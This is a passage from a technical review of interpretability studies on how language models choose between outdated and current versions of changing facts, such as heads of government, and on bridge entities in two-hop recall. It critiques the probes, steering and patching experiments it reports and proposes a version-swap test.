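The direction put the newer name ahead more often than a random direction of the same length did, but the margin varied widely between models. In the smaller Qwen model it did so in 52 per cent of conflicts, against 26 per cent for the random direction, and in the larger one the figures were 62 and 18 per cent. The margins were much smaller in Mistral (29 against 24 per cent) and Llama (38 against 31). In those two models, most of the flips could have come from any disturbance when the two names were nearly tied. Hossain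 and colleagues also computed the direction from averages that included the conflicts they tested it on. On subjects it hadn't come from, it worked in 32 to 54 per cent of conflicts, but they don't give a random comparison for that test. The direction also changed which name was ahead in 15 to 22 per cent of cases without a conflict.

The direction may not represent time. Hossain and colleagues made a second direction using only vectors from plain questions. They took the average for questions on which the model favoured the newer name and subtracted the average for the conflicts. The dated question had helped to identify the conflicts, but none of the vectors came from a dated prompt. The second direction worked about as well on new subjects, in 29 to 54 per cent of conflicts, and none of the differences between the two methods was statistically significant.

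Adding the direction also worked at layer 2 or 3, where patching flipped only 1 to 9 per cent of answers. On new subjects, it did at least as well there as at the layer where patching worked best, and in Mistral it did significantly better (45 against 32 per cent).

The difference makes sense because patching can only transfer what the vector at the last token already contains, while adding a direction can introduce something new. In the early layers, that vector contains little information about the office or the date from the rest of the prompt, so replacing it changes almost nothing. When a direction is added, every later layer works with the changed vector. Adding a direction therefore works well at a layer where the change can influence the rest of the computation, whereas patching works well after most of that computation has happened.

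The direction could also have flipped answers at layer 2 simply because it was large. Residual-stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer, and Hossain and colleagues took the direction from a late layer, so it may be very large compared with the vector at layer 2. They added the random direction only at the late layer, so it's unclear how many answers a random vector of that size would have flipped at layer 2.

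Another measurement fits the finished-answer explanation of the patching results. In early layers, the date changes the vector in almost the same way for every question, with a cosine similarity to the average change of 0.91 to 0.96 (1 means an identical direction). At the best patching layers, the similarity is only 0.36 to 0.51. These later changes differ from question to question, as one would expect if the vectors contained different names rather than mainly a general signal to use the newer version.

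Hossain and colleagues also tried to detect conflicts without asking the dated question, by training a probe on the plain question's vector and testing it on new subjects. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random conflict above a random non-conflict, was 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. An earlier test, in which the same subject could appear in both the training and test data, gave 0.60 to 0.69, so part of that score came from recognising subjects. At the main threshold, the probe detected only 3 to 23 per cent of the conflicts. For now, the only way to learn that a model stores a newer fact than the one it gives to the plain question is to ask it with a date.

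### Attention heads that respond to years

Another way to look for a version-selecting mechanism is to find parts of the model that matter only when a fact depends on the date. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) did this for attention heads, which copy information between positions independently of one another. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

Park and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small parts of a network that can reproduce one behaviour mostly on their own. They treated the heads and MLPs as points in a graph and scored the connections between them. For a connection e and a year T, the score is

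S(e, T) = log p(answer for T) − log p(answer for T, without e)

The researchers kept connections that scored above 0.1, which corresponds to losing about a tenth of the answer's probability. To isolate the effect of time, they contrasted answers that were correct in different years. The changing facts covered 1999, 2004 and 2009 and included the presidents of Argentina and South Korea, the chief executives of Hewlett-Packard and Chrysler, and the clubs of David Beckham and Nicolas Anelka. For comparison, they built circuits for unchanging facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh and the number of sides of a shape.

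In Llama-2-7B, two heads appeared in almost every circuit for changing facts and in none of the others. They are in layers 15 and 18. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads, and found one each in Qwen1.5-7B and Phi-3-mini. They then disabled these heads by setting their output to zero:

| Model | Changing facts | Unchanging facts | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
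| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The first two results columns show the correct answer's average probability among the candidates, as a percentage. The last column shows an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

The damage is selective but small. Without its two temporal heads, Llama-2-7B's average probability for the correct president fell from 80.7 to 75.6 per cent. The averages depend heavily on single categories. Almost all of Phi-3-mini's loss comes from questions about defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7 to 11.5 per cent. Across its other six categories, the average fell by 0.7 percentage points. Nearly half of Llama's loss comes from questions about each year's most popular film. These heads may help a model use a date, but it must also have other ways of doing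 so.

It would help to know how much damage disabling any other head would do. In their own test, Niwa and colleagues compare the effect of disabling each head with that of disabling a random head in the same layer whose contribution is about as large.

Park and colleagues also have more direct evidence that an attention head can carry information about a year. They took the output of the layer-18 head from prompts where Llama answered correctly for a given year, and added it to a prompt where the model answered incorrectly for the same year. In their example, the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012. Their sample source prompt is about South Korea's president in 2009. If they used it for the Russian example, the head must have supplied something about the year rather than Medvedev's name. That would be much better evidence of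 version selection than a patch between two versions of the same question.

The temporal heads also appeared when the prompt gave no number. Park and colleagues replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" and found the same heads, although they had less influence and their scores sometimes fell below the usual threshold. The model has to infer the date before using it to choose a president, so the question has two steps, with 2004 as the bridge entity.

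That makes it one of the few results on changing facts that involve anything like a chain, but there are other possible explanations for it. "Athens" and "2004" often appear together in text, so the model may not need to look up when the Games took place. The heads might also respond to the words "in the year", whatever follows them. Athens also hosted the Summer Olympics in 1896, so the prompt could refer to either year.

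### What "current" means to a model

When a question gives no date, the model must still select a version of the fact. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that models represent the present in at least two ways, which can conflict. A model asked who holds an office therefore may not be looking up the holder at a single, fixed present date.

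Verb tense gives one way to estimate a language model's implied current year. Given "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was" or "were", and given a year far in the future, it continues with "is", "are" or "will". The implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose data ends in December 2023, it was 2022.

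A model's second idea of the present is the year it gives when asked directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with data up to December 2023. The two finished base models gave years that averaged 2011 and 2016, with only about 6 per cent confidence. After training on sample conversations, both consistently gave 2023. When the researchers removed all years from the smaller model's sample conversations, it gave 2021, and when they shifted the years, its answer shifted by about the same amount. So the year a model gives comes largely from the last and smallest part of training.

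We can't tell from either idea which version of a fact the model will use. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked about the most recent holder or winner for 18 recurring facts, including the US president, the German chancellor and the host of the Winter Olympics. The OLMo 2 base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 4 per cent of the time and a real but older answer 81 per cent of the time. The conversation-trained versions declined to answer in 54 per cent of cases and gave the current answer in 25 per cent. Judging by verb tense, the two base models placed the present in 2023 and 2024, close to the end of their data, but they still named people who had left office years before.

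The older answers may not be conflicts, because van Adrichem and colleagues didn't check whether a date would elicit the newer name. But the pattern fits Hossain and colleagues' results. When they asked for "the current, most up-to-date fact", the newer name came out ahead in only 15 to 42 per cent of conflicts, far less often than when they named a year. Base models are poor at following instructions, which may explain part of that gap.

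Telling a model the date doesn't reliably make it use the right verb tense. Developers often put the current date in the system prompt, hidden text that comes before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues wrote "The current year is" followed by each of 351 years. When asked the year, a version of OLMo 2 trained on such prompts answered correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tense shifted to match the stated year only 1.7 per cent of the time. Newer models did better in some cases. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the stated year, and its verb tense matched 53.3 per cent of the time, the highest rate of any model tested.

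Editing the weights also failed to align the model's stated year with its tense boundary. An edit aimed at verb tense moved the boundary to within six years of every target, including 1988 and 2223, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year changed that year but not the boundary. These experiments show that a model can repeat the date it was given while other parts of its output still follow the old one. They measured tense, so they don't show whether a stated year changes which president a model recalls.

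Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried naming events instead of years, with prompts such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The OLMo 2 models mostly continued in the past tense, even for events after their training data ended. Naming an event doesn't seem to have the same effect as giving its year, at least on verb tense in these models. This is another reason to be careful with the Athens result, although Park and colleagues used different models and explicitly asked about a year.

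### What this predicts for two-hop questions

None of these experiments used a two-hop question with a changing bridge entity, so we can only infer how their results apply to "Who is the spouse of the German chancellor?" The most straightforward inference is that a model will often answer the undated question with the spouse of an earlier chancellor, even if it can name the current chancellor when given a date. Telling such a model to use up-to-date information should help less than naming the year.

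When the model chooses a version also matters. To find the right chancellor's spouse, it must identify the chancellor early enough to have layers left for recalling the second fact. If the choice happened only in the upper layers, as Hossain and colleagues' patching results seem to suggest, a date would often take effect too late to help with a chain. If those patches mostly carried finished answers, the choice could happen much earlier. The temporal heads in Llama-2-7B would leave almost half of the network for the second step, and Niwa and colleagues' patches show that a year can already change the vector at the subject's name.

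Moving the date within a question can test whether models resolve the bridge entity at its description. In "As of 2023, who is the spouse of the German chancellor?", the date can change the vector at "chancellor". In "Who is the spouse of the German chancellor as of 2023?", it can affect only later positions. If models do resolve the entity at its description, the first wording should produce Scholz's wife, Britta Ernst, more often than the second.

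A multi-step question also depends on two facts, and the single-fact results don't show that a date cue will affect both equally. With "As of 2017" in front of the question about the headquarters of Dynabook's owner, a model might correctly choose Toshiba but then give its present headquarters, Kawasaki, instead of Tokyo. In that case, the date cue would correct the first step but produce a mixed-version chain.

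Finally, adding a date will probably correct fewer chains than the 61 to 81 per cent for single facts suggests. Those percentages measure only how often the model ranked the newer name above one older name, and when the models had to produce a name themselves, they rarely produced the newer one. In a chain, the model must represent the newer chancellor strongly enough to recall a spouse. There may also be few cases to test. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest conflict rate for heads of state, but 23.5 per cent of 183 changes is only 43, and the model would also have to know both spouses.

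## What probes can read about outdated facts

Adding a date to a question can reveal a newer version of a fact that the model has stored, but the researcher has to ask every question twice. Detecting outdated answers from the model's internal vectors would be quicker. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to do this, but it performed close to chance. Elbadry and colleagues report much better results for detecting temporal drift, their term for a fact having changed since the model's training cutoff.

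Their probe had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, depending on the model, against 0.5 for guessing.

### Five kinds of answer

The test has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, each asking about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. The facts are heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners. Elbadry and colleagues put the questions to six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They labelled a question as drifted if the correct holder's term began after the model's cutoff. A program then compared each answer with the full list of holders and sorted it into one of five main categories. The last column gives the counts for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

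| Category | Drifted? | Model's answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The correct holder | 279 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who left before the cutoff | 130 |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | 190 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | 165 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list of holders | 864 |

Most of the other 1,883 answers were wrong answers to undrifted questions, which the researchers used only to train the probe.

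The table shows that a drifted question usually doesn't produce an outdated answer. In 864 of the 1,219 drifted cases, Llama-2 named someone who had never held the position. Across the six models, this share ranged from 52 to 86 per cent.

In both anachronism and stale recall, the model names someone who had left before its cutoff. But the probe's average score was −5.7 for Llama-2's anachronisms and +4.1 for its stale recalls, where a positive score means "drifted". Elbadry and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe does more than detect the names of past holders. It also means that we can't use the score to determine whether a model used an outdated version of a fact, because the score can be strongly negative when the model did.

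### The year in the prompt

Llama-2's data ended in September 2022, so the model could not have learned that Paris Saint-Germain hired Luis Enrique as head coach in July 2023. The probe must therefore be detecting something that tends to accompany a change rather than knowledge of the change itself.

The most obvious candidate is the year in the question. Drifted questions all ask about years after the cutoff, while most undrifted ones ask about earlier years, so a probe could score well just by reading "2026" in the prompt. Elbadry and colleagues noticed this problem and trained and tested the probe again using only questions about years after the cutoff:

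| Model | Training cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.854 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.825 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.844 |

The layer where the probe worked best also changed in five of the six models. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, it moved from layer 10 to layer 33. This suggests the original probe was partly detecting something different.

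The year could have contributed more than the average drop of 0.07, which Elbadry and colleagues call an upper limit, because the year is still informative after the restriction. Someone who was in office in September 2022 is more likely to have left by 2026 than by 2023, so a probe could still do fairly well by giving later years higher scores. The AUROC fell least for Llama-2, which has about four years of questions after its cutoff, and most for the three models with about two, as we'd expect if the probe still relied on the year. But those three models also had only about 260 drifted questions each, compared with 1,219 for Llama-2, and fewer training examples would also lower the score.

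A probe could also use the kind of position as a clue. Football clubs change coaches more often than countries change prime ministers, so it could give every question about a coach a higher score. The study doesn't report how well a classifier would do with only the year and the kind of position. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how much of the 0.83 to 0.95 depends on anything the model represents about the individual fact.

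### Why confidence doesn't reveal drift

Elbadry and colleagues also tested existing methods for detecting wrong answers, most of which rely on the model's confidence or variation in its answers. These methods had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57, so they were almost useless for detecting drift. One reason is that models can give outdated answers with high confidence. On average, 31 per cent of outdated answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

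Another reason is that the models often answered incorrectly even when the facts hadn't changed. Llama-2 was right on only 279 of about 2,000 questions about unchanged facts. A method that detects wrong answers would also flag many of the questions it got wrong, and these count as false alarms when the aim is to detect drift.

The researchers trained similar probes for correctness and uncertainty and found that the drift probe's direction was nearly at right angles to both, with cosine similarities of at most 0.14. Removing the other two directions from the vectors changed the drift probe's AUROC by no more than 0.001. The drift probe clearly reads something other than confidence. But a probe that read the year and the kind of position would probably pass these tests too, since neither has much to do with whether the model is right.

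### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues compared pairs of models on identical prompts to show that the probe detects what a model learned in training. They chose facts that changed between the two models' training cutoffs. For example, Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, after Llama-2's cutoff but before Qwen-2.5's, so a question about the governor in 2024 is drifted for Llama-2 only. Across twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of the time. Since the prompts were identical, the researchers conclude that nothing in the prompt can explain the difference.

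However, each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff. Suppose Llama-2's probe had learned to flag any year from 2023 onwards, and Qwen's any year from 2025 onwards. On the question about Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama-2's probe would flag the question and Qwen's would not, even if neither model had any information about Shapiro. So a year threshold learned separately for each model could produce this result.

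The outcome is harder to predict for probes trained only on years after the cutoff, because their training data doesn't include the boundary. They could still learn that questions about later years are more likely to be drifted, on a scale that starts at a different point for each model. Llama-2's score for 2024 would then tend to be higher than Qwen's. For a question about 2026, a simple threshold would make both probes fire. The study reports how often only the later model's probe fired (0.0 to 0.2 per cent of the time), but not how often both did, and it doesn't break the results down by year.

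The comparison between Llama-2 and Qwen also seems to include questions from the probes' training data. It uses 985 questions, but the researchers held out only 20 per cent of the facts for testing, about 700 questions. Unless they retrained the probes for this comparison, some of the results must come from facts the probes were trained on, with the right labels. That could help explain why the probes did better here than on held-out facts.

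A useful control would be to train a probe on Qwen's vectors using labels based on Llama-2's cutoff. If this probe worked as well as the original, the difference between the two models could come from the labels and not from what each model had stored. The comparison should also use only held-out facts and a single year that falls after both cutoffs.

### Readable and used information

Even if the probe reads something about the individual fact, the model may not use it. Models do use the year. Elbadry and colleagues ran 33 to 133 pairs of prompts per model and patched vectors from one prompt into the other. The prompts in each pair differed only in the year. In the first half of the network, patching the year's position restored almost all of the donor run's preference for its own answer. In Llama-2, recovery at that position fell below 0.05 from layer 19 onwards, because the information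 had moved to other positions by then.

In Llama-2 and Mistral, it moved to the last token of the subject's name, where recovery peaked at about 1.06 and 0.94. In the other four models, patching the subject's name recovered at most 0.012, and only patches at the end of the prompt had a large effect. The researchers attribute this to the extra tokens that some chat formats place before the reply. Recovery at the end of the prompt peaked in the last layer of all six models, so these patches may simply have carried the finished answer.

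In a separate steering test of drift, the researchers subtracted the average vector for correct answers about heads of government from the average for stale recalls about them. Removing the resulting direction changed none of 300 answers in Llama-2 and 4 to 9 per cent of answers in three other models.

Adding the direction had a much larger effect. On stale recalls, it lowered the logit of the outdated name by 1.7 to 6.5 across five models. The current holder's logit rose by 4.0 in Gemma-2-9B but by no more than 0.7 in the other four, so in most models adding the direction mainly weakened the outdated answer and did little to promote the correct one. It also weakened correct answers in some models, and Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects competition between holders in general, not whether an answer is outdated.

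Even that conclusion needs a comparison with a random direction, which the study doesn't report. The added vector was as long as the average residual-stream vector, and a random vector of that length might also make the model favor its preferred name less strongly. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random directions also changed some preferences.

The steering test also used the difference between two group averages as its direction, not the probe's direction. That difference includes everything that varies between the groups on average, including whether the answers were right, while a trained probe can ignore some of it. The study doesn't report how similar the two directions are, so we don't know whether removing the probe's direction would change any answers.

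A model doesn't always use the information a probe can read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but those vectors had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, vectors at the same positions did influence the answer, although the probe could read little from them. So a probe's failure to read information doesn't show that the model lacks it.

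A probe can also rely on both information the model uses and information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's vectors into many separate features and ranks them by their importance to a probe and to the model's output. Removing features that mattered to both changed the output much more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

An intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because the method itself may have failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checks for this by steering a model at the point where it was about to answer, where the method should have worked if it worked anywhere. The answer didn't change in any of 400 cases, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion from steering. The drift experiment is easier to interpret, because adding the direction did change the logits. Most likely, the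 models don't depend on that direction for their answers, although they could hold similar information in other directions.

### Why the conflict probe did worse

Hossain and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66. A difference in what the probes were meant to detect may explain why this seems to contradict the drift results. One was meant to detect changes after the cutoff, and the other was meant to detect changes where the model has stored both versions of a fact and favours the older one.

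A single change can't normally be both a conflict and drift. Llama-3.1-8B's training data ended in December 2023, so the model could have stored both Angela Merkel and Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany, and the two could conflict. The change from Scholz to Friedrich Merz came in May 2025, after the data ended, so it counts as drift, and the model can't have stored Merz as chancellor. The drift probe's success therefore isn't evidence that probes can detect two competing versions of a fact in a model.

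Drift labels are also easier to guess than conflict labels. Anyone with a list of office-holders and a model's cutoff can work out the drift labels without running the model. To label conflicts, researchers have to question the model, and the answers differ even between similar models. A probe can therefore predict drift labels much better than conflict labels from the year and the kind of position.

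The conflict probe's mistakes suggest that it also learned which positions often produce conflicts, rather than which individual facts do. In Mistral, it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the non-conflicts about heads of state and 26 per cent of those about chief executives, the two positions with the highest conflict rates. For the other three positions, it wrongly flagged 6 to 13 per cent.

Other differences between the studies could have lowered its score. Hossain and colleagues used undated questions and one layer per model, and read the vector before the answer began. Elbadry and colleagues put a year in every question, tried every layer and read the vector at the first word of the answer. The conflict probe also had few training examples. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the data splits contain 209 conflicts in total, but only 101 passed the filter for having stored the newer fact, so around half may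 not have been real conflicts.

Probes might detect conflicts more easily at another position or layer, or with more examples, so we can't conclude from this that conflicts are unreadable. Training both probes on the same model, questions and positions would help, because only the labels would differ.

The version a model is about to give would be a more useful label for our purposes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) includes a small test of a probe that reads the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the model's answer will be current or superseded. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's AUROC was 0.63 on 75 medical questions, compared with 0.41 for a classifier that used only the text. On 36 legal questions, it was 0.32, worse than both guessing and the text classifier's 0.46. The probe did best on policy questions (0.85), but there were only 12 of them.

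### Changeable and unchanging facts

Earlier research had shown that probes can read what kind of fact a question is about. In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) compared relations that change over time, such as a country's president, with relations that don't, such as a person's place of birth. They trained linear probes on six models with about 7 billion parameters and tested them on relations that were absent from the training data.

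The probes distinguished changeable facts from unchanging facts with a single answer, usually with about 85 to 89 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 74 to 88 per cent when the unchanging facts had several answers, such as a country's neighbours. A classifier that saw only the words of the question templates scored 64 and 60 per cent, so the vectors contained more information than those words. Differences in how well known the subjects were didn't explain the results either.

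However, Fierro and colleagues read the vector at the end of a complete statement that included the answer. So the probe might have learned that changeable facts tend to have certain kinds of answer, such as people or football clubs. The template classifier was no test of this because its input didn't include the answers.

*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) later repeated *MULAN*'s tests of confidence and updating, but not its probes. It compared *MULAN* with DynamicQA, a dataset that uses the number of Wikipedia edits to decide whether a fact is temporal. That method can classify the director of a film as a changing fact, even though a film's director doesn't normally change after release. A probe trained on such labels might learn which facts people often edit rather than which facts change.

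We can't tell which president a model recalls just from knowing that it represents the presidency as a changeable fact. The vector could contain the same "changeable" signal whether the model recalls Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

### What to read in a two-hop question

For "Who is the spouse of the German chancellor?", a useful probe would have to show whether the model's vector represents Merkel or Scholz when the model looks up the spouse. None of the probes above was designed to do this. The drift probe also reads the vector too late, because the model has usually found the spouse by the time it starts its answer.

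Training such a probe is difficult because it requires examples in which the version is known. Dated prompts, such as "In 2015, the German chancellor" and "In 2023, the German chancellor", would be the easiest source, but the probe could learn to separate 2015 from 2023 without using any information about the chancellor, which is the same problem as in the drift study. A safer method would be to train the probe on descriptions without dates, such as "the first woman to lead Germany", and then test it on the two-hop question.

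The probe also has to distinguish the chancellor from the final answer. In questions about the chancellor's spouse, the answer for Merkel is always Joachim Sauer, so a probe trained only on those questions might detect his name instead of hers. Training on questions about several facts, such as the chancellor's birthplace and university, would help because the answer changes while the chancellor stays the same.

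The right token position to probe may depend on the model. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the year affected the answer through the subject's name, so the last token of "chancellor" would be a sensible place to look. In the other four models, the year affected the answer at the end of the prompt, and the model might not select a chancellor until then. The probe would have to read a layer before the model retrieves the spouse, and that layer could differ between questions.

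Researchers have read bridge entities, the intermediate answers in multi-step recall, from inside models for facts that don't change. For a changing fact, such as who is chancellor of Germany, reading "Merkel" would not show whether the model used her to find the chancellor's spouse. To test that, researchers would have to replace the model's internal representation of Merkel with that of Scholz and see whether the answer changes from Joachim Sauer to Britta Ernst.

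## What changing the bridge entity inside the model can show

Since 2024, researchers have strengthened, moved and replaced bridge entities inside models to see how the answer changes. Most of these tests use facts that don't change, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in.

### Strengthening the bridge entity

In the 2024 study that used the "Superstition" example, Yang and colleagues slightly strengthened the model's internal representation of the bridge entity instead of replacing it. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types.

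Their entity recall score is the log-probability of the bridge entity's name, read from the end of its description. To check the score for Stevie Wonder, for example, they replaced "the singer of 'Superstition'" with a description of someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the best layer, the bridge entity scored higher with the correct description in 71 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

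A second score, for consistency, covers the step from Stevie Wonder to his mother. It compares the model's next-token probabilities after the two-hop prompt (p₂) with those after the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" (p₁):

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which grows as one set of probabilities gives less weight to the tokens the other favours. Yang and colleagues calculated which small change to the vector would raise the recall score fastest, then checked whether it would also raise consistency. At the best layer, it did so for 61 per cent of prompts in the largest model and up to 65 per cent in the others. In the smallest model, at most 46 per cent of prompts passed both the recall and consistency tests, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

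These averages combine types of question with very different results. For questions asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the consistency test succeeded in 82 to 89 per cent of cases. The answers to these questions change over time, but the study treated each country as having one president.

The consistency score would suit changing facts because it doesn't need a correct answer. A researcher could compare the model's predictions after "The spouse of the German chancellor is" with those after "The spouse of Angela Merkel is" and "The spouse of Olaf Scholz is". But if the model had memorised a direct link from the office to Joachim Sauer, its predictions for the chancellor would also resemble those for Merkel. The small change to the vector shows whether strengthening the model's representation of Stevie Wonder would help, but not how much the original answer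 depended on that representation.

### Decoding the bridge entity and running layers again

Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes, which has the model put the contents of a vector into words. They copied a vector from the two-hop question into a prompt that lists short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the placeholder "x". If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector contained information about him.

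The experiment covered six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, all released in 2023 or 2024. When a model answered the two-hop question correctly, the method found the bridge entity at the end of its description in 46 to 75 per cent of cases. When the model knew both facts but got the two-hop question wrong, the range was similar, at 41 to 78 per cent. So a model can represent the bridge entity, John Lennon, in the right place and still fail to give the answer, Yoko Ono.

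Timing may explain some of these failures. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in correct cases and at layer 11.9 in incorrect ones. If the model finds John Lennon late, it has fewer layers left to recall his spouse. But in Llama 2 13B and the smaller Pythia model, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in incorrect cases.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. This gives the model a second pass through some of its layers without adding outside information. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position.

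Those figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some successes could be luck, and the main results don't include a comparison with unrelated vectors. Extra computation still helps newer models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, adding filler numbers raised Claude Opus 4's two-hop score from 17 to 31 per cent, and repeating the question worked about as well.

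Back-patching could help explain an outdated answer. If it changed the answer from "Joachim Sauer" to "Britta Ernst", the model must have had some access to Scholz, because the patch came from its own run on the same question. The model might have recalled him too late to look up his spouse, or the second pass might have caused it to recall a different chancellor.

### Replacing the bridge entity

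In *CaKE*, a paper mainly about editing stored facts, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) replaced the bridge entity in prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". They changed the representation of France at the last token to one of China and counted a success if the model answered "Renminbi". They also kept France and changed "official currency" to "capital", which should give "Paris".

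Replacing the entity worked in 85 per cent of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, while replacing the relation worked in only 56 and 55 per cent. The models can therefore usually apply the second relation to a new entity, but this part of the experiment has no success rates for control vectors. As with Hossain and colleagues' patches, a late patch at the last token could also have transferred the finished answer, "Renminbi", instead of the entity, China.

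Yao and colleagues also divided the questions that models got wrong despite knowing both facts into two groups. In the first, the model could use the same bridge entity in another question, and in the second, it never could. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last token in 60 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second. Back-patching tended to help more when the entity was usually present, while copying the vector from the end of the description to the end of the prompt tended to help more when it was usually missing.

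Outdated answers could arise in the same way. A model might retrieve Scholz at "chancellor" but fail to carry that information to the last token, and instead answer "Joachim Sauer" from a memorised link. A probe at "chancellor" would then detect the updated chancellor even though the model names the outdated spouse.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known swap of this kind in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. When they turned down the Texas features and turned up California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

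Their analysis also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. So even when a swap succeeds, the bridge entity may not be the only source of the original answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made a smaller change, to 12 neurons at the last token. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which requires the model to go from Simba to Scar. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model answered "Simba".

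Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 10 or 11 of Yavuz's 20 chains well enough for the test. After the patch, they started their answer with the bridge entity in 26 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never changed which answer scored higher. But patching in neuron values from a different chain also typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the correct answer's lead over the bridge entity, so part of the effect came from disturbing the original answer rather than from adding Simba.

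The experiment also makes the model stop at Simba when it should continue to Scar, instead of swapping one bridge entity for another. To find out which chancellor a model used, researchers would need a patch that leaves the second step working.

### Swapping an old fact for a new one

The published test closest to a swap between versions of a fact uses artificial changes. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained three models on false facts, such as that the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. Shi then asked the models for the official language of Lipnitskaya's country, a two-hop question whose answer should change from Russian to Latvian.

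Shi took the vector for the new entity from a neutral sentence, "This is about Latvia", and inserted it into the model at the end of the description of the country. Models trained in the usual ways had answered 21 to 28 per cent of these questions correctly, partly because such training often leaves the bridge entity poorly represented. With the new entity inserted, accuracy rose to 54–55 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, 35–45 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 45–51 per cent in Qwen3-8B. When Shi inserted the old entity or an unrelated one instead, accuracy was at most 20 per cent.

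Shi also did the reverse swap, putting the old entity back into models trained with a method designed to represent the new entity properly. The score fell from 51–53 per cent to 12–31 per cent.

These results show that models can combine a newly inserted entity with a fact they already store. But the scores count only answers that match the new chain, so they don't measure how often the old entity led to the old answer. An answer of "Russian" would score the same as a nonsensical one. These edits also differ from a change of chancellor, because only one of the two facts appeared in the model's ordinary training text and nothing ties the facts to different periods.

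Shi's patch also helped models that hadn't learned any false facts. Inserting a clean vector for the true bridge entity raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 51 to 68 per cent, with similar gains in the other two models. A swap can therefore make a model better at the second step than it is on its own.

### A version swap for real changes

No published study seems to have done this with two people who really held the same office at different times. The following design is therefore a proposal that adapts Shi's patches to naturally changing facts.

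The test and the success rate for each version can only be used on a model that has learned both chains. For a model whose training data ends in 2023, Merkel is the outdated chancellor and Scholz is the updated one.

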